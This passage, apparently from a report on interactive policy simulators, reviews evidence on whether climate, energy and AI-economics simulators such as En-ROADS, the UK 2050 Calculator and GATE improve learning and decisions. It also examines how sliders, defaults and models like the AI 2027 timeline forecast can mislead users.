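An outside committee chaired by Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, reviewed C-ROADS and recommended it for widespread use. En-ROADS uses much of C-ROADS's climate component, and researchers have used En-ROADS in peer-reviewed work. The review does not cover the energy markets and technology costs that most critics of En-ROADS dispute, because C-ROADS does not model them.

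### The UK 2050 Calculator and its four levels of effort

The physicist David MacKay became chief scientific adviser to Britain's energy and climate ministry in 2009, a year after publishing *Sustainable Energy – Without the Hot Air*. The book added up how much energy Britain uses and how much each clean source could physically supply. In 2010 the ministry released the 2050 Calculator, a public tool based on the same kind of arithmetic. Its users had to meet what was then the legal target, cutting Britain's emissions to 80 per cent below the 1990 level by 2050, while keeping energy supply and demand in balance.

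For most of about forty sectors, the user chooses a level of effort:

- Level 1 means little or no attempt to cut emissions.
- Level 2 is ambitious, but most experts would consider it reasonable.
- Level 3 is very ambitious and needs major changes or technical breakthroughs.
- Level 4 is close to the limit of what is physically possible.

For nuclear power, level 1 meant no new plants and level 4 meant about 50 large stations. For home heating, the average indoor temperature rose from 17.5 °C to 20 °C at level 1 and fell to 16 °C at level 4. The Calculator used letters instead of numbers for options that differed in kind rather than effort, such as the choice of heating fuel.

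En-ROADS users set a price or a subsidy, and the model calculates how much gets built. In the Calculator, users directly choose what exists in 2050. If they select 50 nuclear stations, the model includes all 50, whether or not any company would have paid for them. This makes the Calculator easier to follow, but it can't show which policy would produce the chosen outcome. Its levels also combine things a government controls, such as planning permission for wind farms, with things it can only influence, such as where people set their thermostats.

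The ministry consulted engineers, companies and campaigners about the levels for each sector. It then published the first version with a call for evidence, and revised it in 2011 after outsiders sent corrections. Anyone could download the whole model as an Excel spreadsheet and change its formulas as well as its inputs. En-ROADS publishes its equations, but its model files are proprietary, so outsiders who want to change a structural assumption need either a licence or the makers' help.

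The web version also came with complete pathways chosen by organisations that disagreed with each other, including Friends of the Earth, the Campaign to Protect Rural England and the grid operator National Grid. Unlike a single default, these let visitors load one pathway and see exactly where it differed from another, for example on nuclear power or onshore wind.

More than twenty countries and regions have built their own versions by adapting the spreadsheet, including China, South Korea, Belgium, South Africa and India. In India's version, level 4 is called "heroic effort". A worldwide version followed in 2015. *The Global Calculator v23* lets users transfer a pathway from the web page to the spreadsheet by pasting in 60 numbers. In 2020 the British government released a successor for its new net-zero target and named it after MacKay, who had died in 2016.

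### webDICE and the search for the best tax

In the early 2010s, researchers at the University of Chicago built webDICE, a version of DICE that runs in a web browser. Users could run the model without a climate policy, enter their own policy, or have the model find the carbon tax that maximises welfare. They could also change the climate sensitivity, the damage function and the cost of cutting emissions.

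Unlike En-ROADS and the Calculator, webDICE let users separately set pure time preference and curvature, the two value judgements at the centre of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, and see how the recommended tax changed. In 2007, Nordhaus had put Stern's values into DICE, and the optimal carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. Before webDICE, readers without modelling software could not check such results themselves.

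A recommended tax depends on both the user's values and every factual assumption in the model, so two people who get recommended taxes of $20 and $200 have to swap settings one at a time to find out where they disagree. If they instead enter the same tax path, any difference in warming comes almost entirely from their factual assumptions, because their values then affect the simulated world only through how much people save.

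### Ranges, defaults and uncertainty

| | En-ROADS | UK 2050 Calculator | webDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main choices | Taxes, subsidies and other measures | What the country builds and uses in 2050 | A carbon tax or emissions limit, or a search for the best one |
| Factual assumptions | In a separate menu | Mostly in the spreadsheet | Next to the policy settings |
| Value judgements | A discount rate, used only for the social cost of carbon | None as a setting | Pure time preference and curvature |
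| Starting point | Current trends continue | Every sector at level 1 | Nordhaus's values |

Simulators differ in how they set the end of a slider, though to a user it looks like the limit of what is possible. Level 4 in the Calculator refers to physical limits, which engineers can argue about. Climate Interactive based the ranges in En-ROADS on the policies people have proposed, and calls the choice "somewhat subjective". The carbon price stops at $250 a tonne of carbon dioxide, which adds $660 to the price of a ton of coal, while the separate coal tax stops at about $150 a ton. A user who pushes each slider to its end and compares the temperatures might conclude that carbon prices work much better than coal taxes, when much of the difference comes from where the sliders stop.

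Climate Interactive also points out that policies at the same slider position are not necessarily equally difficult. Ending most deforestation and paying half the price of every electric vehicle are both maximum settings, but they would meet very different opposition. The Calculator's common scale of 1 to 4 makes it more tempting to treat equal positions as equally difficult, because it presents level 3 for wind farms and level 3 for home insulation as similar amounts of effort.

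A simulator's default settings matter as much as the ranges users can choose from. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* bases its defaults mainly on history, the International Energy Agency's projection of stated policies, and the NGFS scenario for current policies. *En-ROADS Baseline Scenario* states that the baseline "is not a forecast of what is most likely to happen", but many users will still read it as one. *En-ROADS Updated with New Baseline Scenario* reports that the December 2020 revision lowered the baseline's projected warming from 4.1 to 3.6 °C, and the damage function later lowered it to 3.3 °C. Together, these two revisions changed the projection by 0.8 °C, four times as much as shifting subsidies from fossil fuels to renewables does.

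En-ROADS shows the temperature in 2100 as a single number, to two decimal places if the user hovers over it. Its default climate sensitivity is 3 °C, and the IPCC's current likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C. If warming scaled in proportion to sensitivity, the baseline's 3.3 °C could be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.4 °C. The true spread is narrower because the oceans take centuries to warm fully, but even a spread half as wide would be larger than the effect of most single policies. Users can discover this by moving the sensitivity slider, but they may not think to. The British Calculator gave low and high estimates for costs, which depend on uncertain fuel and technology prices, but a single figure for emissions. The Global Calculator's *temperature estimation* relies on an IPCC chart that shows a range of warming for each total of carbon dioxide emitted, so the uncertainty is part of the result's source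 and users don't have to look for it in a menu.

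## Do people learn or decide better after using a simulator?

Nearly 500,000 people have used En-ROADS or C-ROADS, according to MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure what they gained. Someone who uses a simulator might learn how a system works, become more willing to act, agree more easily with other people, or make a better decision. Each effect needs its own test, because a person can leave a workshop eager to act and still support a policy that fails.

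Most of the evidence comes from workshops, where a facilitator leads the session and answers questions. People who try GATE or the Econ Scenario Explorer will mostly do so alone, perhaps for a few minutes.

### What people learn in a workshop

*World Climate* is a role-play in which participants act as delegates to UN climate talks. They negotiate pledges to cut emissions, and C-ROADS calculates the warming that would follow. The first round of pledges typically misses the 2 °C goal, so the delegates negotiate again. A session takes one and a half to three hours.

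*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. The analysis covers the 42 per cent of the 2,042 participants who were new to the game and answered enough of both surveys. Each effect size in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By the convention the researchers cite, 0.3 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

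| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the human role in climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Correct answers on how carbon dioxide builds up | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of likely impacts (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | – | – | 0.38 |
| Hope | – | – | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | – | – | 0.28 |

The question about carbon dioxide is the best test of understanding. The gas keeps building up as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb, even if emissions are falling. Many more participants answered correctly after the session, but half still got it wrong.

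The study only compared participants' answers before and after the session, so it can't separate the effect of C-ROADS from that of the role-play, the facilitator's opening talk on climate change, or answering the same questions twice. People who disliked the session may also have skipped the second survey. However, 16 of the 39 sessions were compulsory parts of courses or programmes unrelated to climate change, so the participants weren't all enthusiasts. The research team included people who built C-ROADS, and some of the team ran sessions.

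Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) studied people with more power in *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*. The 949 participants in 37 sessions included state representatives, diplomats and executives in technology, energy and finance. Some sessions were role-plays and others were workshops without assigned roles. The conference summary again describes surveys before and after the sessions and mentions no control group. It reports statistically significant gains but not their size. Only about 290 people, or 31 per cent, completed both surveys.

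After the sessions, participants were better at recognising that carbon prices, methane cuts and efficient buildings have large effects, and that planting trees, storing carbon in soil and removing carbon dioxide from the air with machines do little to cut emissions in the near term. En-ROADS, which several of the researchers helped to build, gives the same results. The gains therefore show that participants' views moved towards the model's results, which counts as learning only where the model is right.

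That caveat matters more for AI, where far less is settled. A user of Anthropic's explorer who reports that average wages rise in all three scenarios is correct about the model, but may only have absorbed its default assumption about capital supply.

### Eight minutes alone with En-ROADS

*Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection measures* (Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler, 2024) tested En-ROADS without a workshop. The three psychologists did not help build En-ROADS. They randomly assigned students at a German distance-learning university to four groups and analysed 249 responses. Most students at the university have jobs, and the average age in the sample was 32.

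Three of the groups had eight minutes to find settings in En-ROADS that would limit warming to 1.5 °C. One group explored freely, one explored with extra information about the settings, and one followed step-by-step advice. The control group spent eight minutes studying two screenshots, one showing the default settings and the other showing a solution that met the target.

Participants then rated how strongly nine factors influence warming, and the groups differed significantly on seven. Simulator users rated carbon pricing, a breakthrough in zero-carbon energy, and population and economic growth higher than the control group did. They rated taxes on fossil fuels, subsidies for renewables, and efficiency in transport and in buildings lower. None of the individual differences would remain significant after a strict correction for chance findings across nine tests, which would require a p-value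 below 0.0056; the lowest was 0.007.

Carbon pricing rose and fossil fuel taxes fell, which is odd because both make fossil fuels more expensive. This may be because the carbon price slider in En-ROADS goes much further than the coal tax slider, so users may have learned the limits of the sliders.

Several of the lessons that people drew alone differ from those that leaders drew in workshops:

| | After a workshop, compared with before | After eight minutes alone, compared with screenshots |
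|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | More people saw it as high-impact | Higher ratings |
| Efficient buildings | More people saw them as high-impact | Lower ratings |
| New zero-carbon energy | More people saw research funding as low-impact | Higher ratings for a breakthrough |
| Carbon removal | More people saw it as low-impact | More people chose it as the strongest option |
| Planting trees | More people saw it as low-impact | No clear difference |

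The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because the control group had seen a complete solution, which may have raised its opinion of every measure in it, and because funding research is different from achieving a breakthrough. The carbon removal result is still concerning. Landmann and colleagues regard the users' belief in carbon removal as false, because current technology can remove only small amounts and uses a lot of energy. They suggest that users grew frustrated with the small effect of each slider and put their hopes in something the simulation did not cover. But En-ROADS does include carbon removal, so some users may have formed that belief by trying it. A facilitator could have corrected them immediately.

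The groups did not differ significantly in their concern about climate change, beliefs about its effects or motivation to act. This result doesn't prove that the role-play causes the gains in workshops. The experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations), and the *World Climate* gains were smaller.

The largest effect was on confidence. Participants rated how much they agreed that tools such as En-ROADS helped them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones, and their group explained 20 per cent of the variation in ratings. Those who explored freely with extra information were the most confident. But the control group had never used the simulator, so it had little reason to agree. The groups gave similar verdicts on nine real proposals from the 2021 Glasgow climate summit and the German government's coalition agreement.

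### Sliders against four fixed scenarios

Riskmeter is a web tool for designing Switzerland's electricity supply in 2035. Users move sliders for 13 options, such as solar cells, nuclear power and energy savings, and immediately see the effects on seven things, including the climate, air pollution and cost.

In *Are interactive web-tools for environmental scenario visualization worth the effort?*, Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019) tested whether an interactive tool was better than an ordinary web page. They randomly divided 313 Swiss adults who did not work or study in the energy field into two groups. One group used an adapted version of Riskmeter, and the other read a page with four ready-made scenarios, each with a short description. The page consisted of screenshots from the tool, so both groups saw the same kind of graphics. Participants then answered seven true-or-false questions using the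 website they had been given.

| Average result | Interactive tool | Four fixed scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.03 |
| Wrong answers | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| "Don't know" answers | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| Own rating of understanding (6 to 42) | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Trust in the information (7 to 49) | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Engagement (7 to 49) | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Minutes on the website | 6.1 | 5.7 |

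The interactive group, which used sliders, did significantly worse on the quiz than the group that read fixed scenarios. No other difference in the table was significant. The interactive group scored about 0.27 standard deviations lower, a loss similar in size to many of the *World Climate* gains. Guessing would have produced about 2.8 correct answers. The fixed-scenario group averaged 1.25 more than that, and the interactive group only 0.72 more.

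Although the slider users understood less, they rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did. Evaluators who only asked people whether the tool had helped them would have missed the problem.

The result is more credible because Xexakis and Trutnevyte had built Riskmeter and had no obvious reason to want it to fail. However, the quiz may have been harder for slider users. One statement was that electricity's effect on local air pollution is low "in any scenario". Readers of the fixed page could check this by comparing four pictures, while slider users had to search through a vast number of combinations. The difficulty is realistic, because people often use simulators to learn what holds across many futures. But the quiz did not test the main advantage of sliders, letting users examine a future nobody has prepared for them.

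Xexakis and Trutnevyte suspect that the tool gave people too much to take in at once. Earlier experiments they cite fit that explanation only loosely. In one, people who used an interactive tool did better than people who saw educational slides at a simple task with a single goal, finding the appliance with the lowest lifetime cost. Two other experiments used interactive graphics to explain medical risks. One found no difference from fixed graphics, and the other found signs of lower understanding.

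In both groups, people who spent longer on the website tended to score higher. The extra time might have helped, though these people may also have been more conscientious. Comfort with numbers and skill at using websites were linked to better scores too, but age and education were not.

Some people hardly use the interactive features. Landmann and colleagues cite research on statistics teaching in which many learners studied the simulation carefully but changed nothing unless someone guided them. Asking users to guess the result first may get them more involved. In experiments by Yea-Seul Kim, Katharina Reinecke and Jessica Hullman (2017), people who predicted data before seeing them, and then explained the data to themselves, remembered and understood them better than a control group. The technique needs care in an AI simulator, because users would be comparing their guesses with a model's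 projection rather than a recorded fact.

The display format is also worth testing. MIT Sloan's list of research on its simulators includes a 2026 preprint by Fischer and colleagues that compares graphs with animation in En-ROADS.

### Motivation and later action

In the *World Climate* study, people whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more eager to learn and act, but gains in knowledge had no such link. This suggests that much of the motivation comes from the emotional side of a workshop, although the study can't show which change caused which. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as those who supported it. Climate Interactive's *New Study* also reports consistent results across social and political groups for a role-play based on En-ROADS.

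People may not act on the intentions they state minutes or days after a workshop. To look for later action, Rooney-Varga and colleagues interviewed 42 people in their study of decision-makers. Most said they had taken or planned some action, ranging from cutting their own emissions to introducing an internal carbon price, a charge that a company applies to its own emissions when assessing investments. About a quarter said that contact with other participants had influenced what they learned and how they planned to act, an effect that a web page used alone cannot have.

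These interviews are weak evidence that workshops change what organisations do. They count planned actions together with completed ones, and people who agree to talk to the simulator's makers are probably among the most enthusiastic participants. Some may have acted anyway, and the interviews include no similar leaders who missed the workshop for comparison.

*Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, an abstract on an En-ROADS project with more than 1,500 leaders, compares policymakers' public statements before and after the sessions. A preliminary analysis found a more positive tone about climate change and more sophisticated vocabulary afterward. Unlike self-reports, this measure doesn't depend on participants' memory or goodwill, but it doesn't show whether policymakers voted differently.

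Motivating people to act is also harder to count as a success for an AI tool than for a climate simulator. Climate workshops encourage people to reduce a well-established danger. Anthropic's explorer gives no probability for its extreme scenario and includes no policies that an alarmed user could support.

### Agreement and the quality of decisions

Few of these studies tested people's decisions. *Taking Action to Reduce Waste* (Czaika and Selin) tested them with a negotiation game about recycling and composting paper coffee cups. Each of the 74 teams had five players, representing a coffee chain, a cup manufacturer, a recycler, a composter and a waste haulier. Each player had private goals worth points, and the team had to settle five issues together.

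In 39 teams, the cup manufacturer received a model that calculated how much carbon dioxide each option would save. The other 35 teams received no model, but their players together held all the data needed to build one. An agreement counted as "favourable" if it achieved either the largest possible cut in emissions or the highest possible points total; no agreement could achieve both.

| | Teams | Favourable agreements | Average time (minutes) | Average points |
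|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built their own model | 27 | 12 (44%) | 46.8 | 719 |
| Used the model they received | 32 | 8 (25%) | 45.8 | 716 |
| Used no model | 15 | 4 (27%) | 51.0 | 682 |

Czaika and Selin conclude that using a model can improve the chances of a favourable agreement without lengthening the talks, but their results support this only weakly. Teams that built a model did better than teams that used a ready-made one, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.0975). The difference between teams that built a model and teams without one was even less certain. Average times and points did not differ significantly either.

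Teams without a model had a lower average score only because one of them failed to agree and scored zero. The other 14 must have averaged about 731 points, more than the teams that used a model. The game provides almost no evidence on whether using a model helps teams agree, because 73 of the 74 teams did.

The teams in the table also chose for themselves whether to use a model. To build one, players had to pool data that they could have kept to themselves, so the teams that did may simply have been more cooperative. Players' comfort with numbers did not explain who used a model, but Czaika and Selin did not rule out differences in cooperation.

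Sorting the teams by what they received avoids this problem, and it makes the ready-made model look worse. Seven teams ignored the model they were given, and eight neither received nor built one. Four of these 15 teams reached a favourable agreement. No matter how those four are split between the two groups, at most 31 per cent of the teams that received a model reached a favourable agreement, compared with at least 34 per cent of those that didn't. The results give no sign that providing a model helped, but there are too few teams to conclude that it did harm.

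Czaika and Selin used a stronger design in *Model use in sustainability policy making*. They randomly assigned players to one of four ways of preparing a policy recommendation, including running a model and listening to a briefing. One of their tests of quality was whether the results of a player's policy matched the player's stated priorities. This test suits contested subjects because the researcher doesn't have to decide which goals are right. Czaika's doctoral thesis concludes from its studies that learning about a model's insights helps people make decisions and that using the model helps more.

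People can make better decisions without understanding much about the system they are managing. In *Experiment with Simulation Models in Water Resources Negotiations*, Reitsma, Zigurs and colleagues (1996) asked players representing hydropower, farming and flood control to agree on when to release water from two reservoirs. Using a simulation model gave the players only limited help in understanding how the water system behaved, although it helped them in other ways.

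### From climate tools to AI tools

All these experiments concern climate, energy, water, waste or other subjects outside the economics of AI. Anthropic's survey took place before the explorer came out and covered what people expected from AI, so it doesn't show whether people learn from a simulator of AI's economic effects.

Riskmeter's users had difficulty with 13 sliders, and GATE's users are likely to have at least as much difficulty because it has far more settings. The explorer is simpler, and Anthropic presents it alongside three finished scenarios. Xexakis and Trutnevyte suggested a similar approach, in which users see varied examples before building their own, but did not test it.

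If the coffee-cup game's result for teams that built their own model proves reliable, officials, employers and unions could also build a simple model together before opening the explorer. They could write their own figures for capability, adoption and productivity on a whiteboard, multiply them and argue about each one.

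## How can a model with sliders mislead its user?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks that climate models such as DICE do harm. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, considered even that verdict generous, because the models can lead policymakers to believe that economists know far more than they do.

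Pindyck's main complaint is that modellers choose some inputs almost freely, and that these inputs have huge effects on the results. Nordhaus used DICE to put the social cost of carbon at $11 a tonne, while Stern's work with PAGE implied more than $200. Pindyck attributes most of the gap to the discount rate and calls the model itself "almost a distraction", because the choice of rate largely determines the answer. He slightly overstates the case, since new damage estimates and other revisions also helped raise the official American figure from $51 to $190.

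Pindyck accepts models as teaching aids. Early versions of DICE helped economists understand how emissions lead to warming and lost output. But he objects to using a number from such a model to set a tax. People can use a public simulator for either purpose, and the screen looks the same in both cases.

John Weyant, and Gilbert Metcalf with James Stock, viewed the models more favourably in the same journal symposium. According to Pindyck, they think the models can help governments design and compare policies if used properly. Pindyck also lists the usual arguments for the models. All models simplify, and a government that has to put a price on carbon needs some way to calculate it. Experts who don't use a formal model still rely on a mental one, which nobody else can inspect. Modellers can also assign probability distributions to uncertain inputs and run the model thousands of times.

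Pindyck rejects the last of these arguments because nobody knows the right distributions. In earlier work, he took three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and got very different answers for how much society should pay to avoid it. Drawing parameters at random also leaves the equations unchanged. A curve that matches DICE's loss at 3 °C but grows with the cube of warming gives a loss of 25 per cent at 6 °C, twice as much as DICE's own curve. A distribution for the coefficient cannot show which curve is right.

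Pindyck would instead ask experts how likely a catastrophe is and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. In one example, set 50 years ahead, Pindyck assumes a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of GDP, a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of losing half. The expected loss is 7.5 per cent of that year's GDP. Its present value is 4.6 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent, and 0.7 per cent at 5 per cent. The discount rate still changes the answer sevenfold, but the calculation is short enough for everyone to see this. However, the experts' probabilities may rest on no better evidence than the damage functions Pindyck wants to replace.

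### Moving one slider at a time

Many people explore a simulator by moving one slider, looking at the result, and resetting it before trying the next. Professional modellers often do the same, and call it one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how few of the possible combinations of settings this method covers.

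Suppose every slider starts in the middle of its range. The possible settings of two sliders form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of k sliders form a cube in k dimensions. Someone who moves one slider at a time travels only along the lines from the centre to the middle of each face. All those lines lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, lie outside it. For an even number of sliders, the ball fills this share of the cube:

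π^(k/2) / ((k/2)! · 2^k).

| Number of sliders | Share of all combinations inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 5 (the explorer's questions) | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 13 (Riskmeter) | 0.01% |
| 40 (GATE has slightly more) | 0.0000000000000000003% |

Even these figures overstate how much of the space the user explores, because the user visits only a few lines inside the ball. Saltelli (2016) compares the result for ten inputs to "total blindness" about what a model does when all its inputs can move, which is too strong for a model whose results depend mostly on a few inputs. By Epoch AI's account, GATE's results depend most on four parameters, and with four the ball fills 31 per cent of the space. But someone first has to find out which four matter most, and moving one input at a time can miss an input that has an effect only in combination with others.

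Anthropic's explorer is a simple example, because it multiplies capability, adoption and the gain per task. In the modest scenario, productivity rises by about 0.7 per cent. Raising only capability to its value in the extreme scenario lifts that figure to 1.8 per cent, while raising only adoption gives 2.2 per cent and raising only the gain per task gives 1.9 per cent. A user who added these three increases to the original 0.7 per cent would expect productivity to rise by about 4.4 per cent when all three inputs change, but the correct figure is 14.4 per cent.

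Professionals also fail to explore the range of possible inputs properly. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed highly cited papers and found this failure in 42 per cent of them.

### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the web page within a few weeks. Part of its appeal was the research published with it, including a model that calculated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply.

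The simpler version of the model used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks and finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds, say, 80 per cent of the time. This "time horizon" was about 15 minutes in early 2025. Two of the forecasters guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.

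The model gave a little under half its weight to a curve on which the horizon doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The doubling times add up to

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

however many doublings there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value and whatever length of task a superhuman coder has to manage. The table shows how much depends on the 10 per cent. It assumes about 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out the model's other steps.

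| Each doubling takes | Months to reach a 1.5-month horizon | Months to reach a 10-year horizon | Months to reach any horizon at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 45 | 73 | No limit |
| 5% less time | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% less time (the model's choice) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less time | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The two forecasters disagreed 80-fold about how capable the AI would have to be, but on the model's curve this disagreement changes the date by only eight months. With constant doubling times, it would change the date by more than two years. The original model drew many of its inputs at random to represent uncertainty but kept the 10 per cent fixed, so the published range of dates did not reflect uncertainty about that figure.

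A Reddit user tested the model by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model's "exponential" option turned out to accelerate as well, because another part of the model made AI speed up AI research. Someone who chose that option to remove the acceleration would have removed only some of it. Even the graph that the group had shared with the public did not come from the model. Lifland told titotal that it was meant to give a "rough sense" of the results.

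The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. One programming error had made the median date nine months earlier. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, and a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

But the group stood by the curve and said it should have given the curve more weight. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve has to turn vertical at some point. This argument supports eventual acceleration, but not a particular rate or an early start. The group says it is still highly uncertain about the curve's exact form.

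The model's builders responded to the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is reasonable, but it shows another danger of moving one input at a time. If a user changes only the starting horizon, the model still produces a date, even though its builders consider that combination of inputs wrong.

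The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the group's next model, an interactive website. Users who doubt the accelerating curve can now switch to steady exponential growth or something slower. With the forecasters' median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. Most of the change came from modeling differently how AI speeds up AI research, which had a larger effect than all the new evidence from the previous eight months.

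*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other ways of setting the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The forecasters gave most weight to the speed-up, partly because disagreements about the shape of the time-horizon curve could lead to "vastly different predictions".

The forecast has since returned to roughly its original date. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The update responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Because the new forecast relies on different evidence, it doesn't vindicate the 2025 curve. It also doesn't refute titotal, who attacked the reasons for the original date and declined to offer another.

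### Probabilities that hold only inside the model

When the AI Futures Project corrected its first model, the estimated probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. Most of that change came from repairs to the model rather than news about AI. The original estimate reflected uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the equations or the code were wrong.

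Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith named this problem in *Escape from model-land* (2019). Model-land is the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true. There, the policy that does best in the model is the best policy, and a 90 per cent range contains the right answer nine times out of ten. In the real world, even a small error in the equations can make a forecast badly wrong, however carefully the modeller measures the inputs. Thompson and Smith warn against ruling out outcomes that a model cannot produce, because doing so sets the probability of a big surprise at zero.

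They describe two ways to judge how far to trust a model. Forecasters who make many short-term predictions, as weather forecasters do, can compare them with what happened. For one-off events in the distant future, experts have to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. The IPCC did this in its 2013 report, which rated the range covering 90 per cent of climate model results for 2100 as only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent.

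Lifland makes a similar adjustment. The new model gave a median of late 2030 for AI that can do all of a company's programming, but Lifland forecast mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland also put the date by which such AI is 90 per cent likely to arrive at 2085, rather than the model's 2062. GATE has no equivalent adjustment for doubts about the model itself. Its uncertainty setting represents investors' doubts about AI.

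### Defaults as anchors

An arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it. In a 1974 article, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel in front of participants and then asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

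Experience may offer some protection against the influence of defaults. Åsa Löfgren and colleagues (2012) asked people registering for a conference of environmental economists whether they wanted to pay to offset the emissions from their travel, and varied which answer was preselected. The default had no significant effect on these experts' choices. But they knew the subject well, and few users of an AI simulator have a settled view on the returns to software research.

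Neither study tested a simulator's defaults. Unlike a number on a wheel, a default carries information, so a user who knows nothing about a parameter may be wise to accept the builder's value. But the user may then forget having accepted it. For example, someone who leaves GATE's discount setting unchanged adopts a view of future generations that the publications cited for that setting do not support.

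Readers can also misunderstand where a model's default results come from. When the AI Futures Project launched its new website, the page opened with results from Lifland's inputs, as a note in the top left corner explained. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), four newspapers nevertheless presented those results as the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was December 2030, while Lifland's was January 2035. The group then changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs, so it would now be correct to attribute the default results to him, but a visitor can still mistake one person's guesses for the model's finding.

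### When the solver fails

Some errors are easy to spot. When titotal entered the year 2030 into the formula for AI 2027's accelerating curve, the answer contained the square root of a negative number, which cannot be the length of a task.

A failure in GATE may be much harder to notice. Its step-by-step search may stop at the best path, or at a much worse one that no small change would improve. The graph can look equally smooth in both cases.

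Epoch AI advises users who see a strange result to change an input slightly and look for a jump in the output. This is sensible, but it depends on which results the user finds strange. A user who expects slow growth will check an explosive result and accept a faulty slow one, while a user who expects explosive growth will do the opposite. The test also misses any error that affects all neighbouring settings in the same way.

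Potlogea and Ho switched on all three of GATE's optional settings when they argued that rapid growth was a robust result. Epoch AI has since written that these settings can make the simulation "especially unstable". Nothing suggests that Potlogea and Ho's run failed, but a reader cannot tell from the growth figures alone whether it did.

### Choosing inputs for the sake of the result

Even when a model solves its equations correctly, a user can choose settings that produce the answer they already wanted. Pindyck argues that any of the three models behind the US social cost of carbon can give a few dollars a tonne or several hundred, and that changing the discount rate is probably enough. The modeller can then present a personal opinion as the output of a scientific model. An advocate could do the same with the explorer's capital supply setting, which determines whether average wages rise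 or fall.

People also do this without meaning to, when a result looks wrong and they adjust an uncertain input until it looks right. Sometimes that is good practice. Lifland tried to avoid bias by estimating how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes before working out what the answers implied for the curve. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling needs 93 per cent of the effort of the last, and comparing weeks with years suggested 70 per cent. Lifland chose 92 per cent for the new model because 70 per cent fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other forecasts. The poor fit is a sound reason to reject a number. Disagreement with other forecasts is a weaker reason, because if every forecaster corrects towards the others, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

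In a footnote to the August 2026 update, the forecasters admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose inputs. They had tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland had seen some. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on revenue, time horizons and programmers' speed-up, gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three after years of forecasting the same event. It would have been a better test if three people had each set the inputs for one method without seeing the others' work.

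### What the builders want

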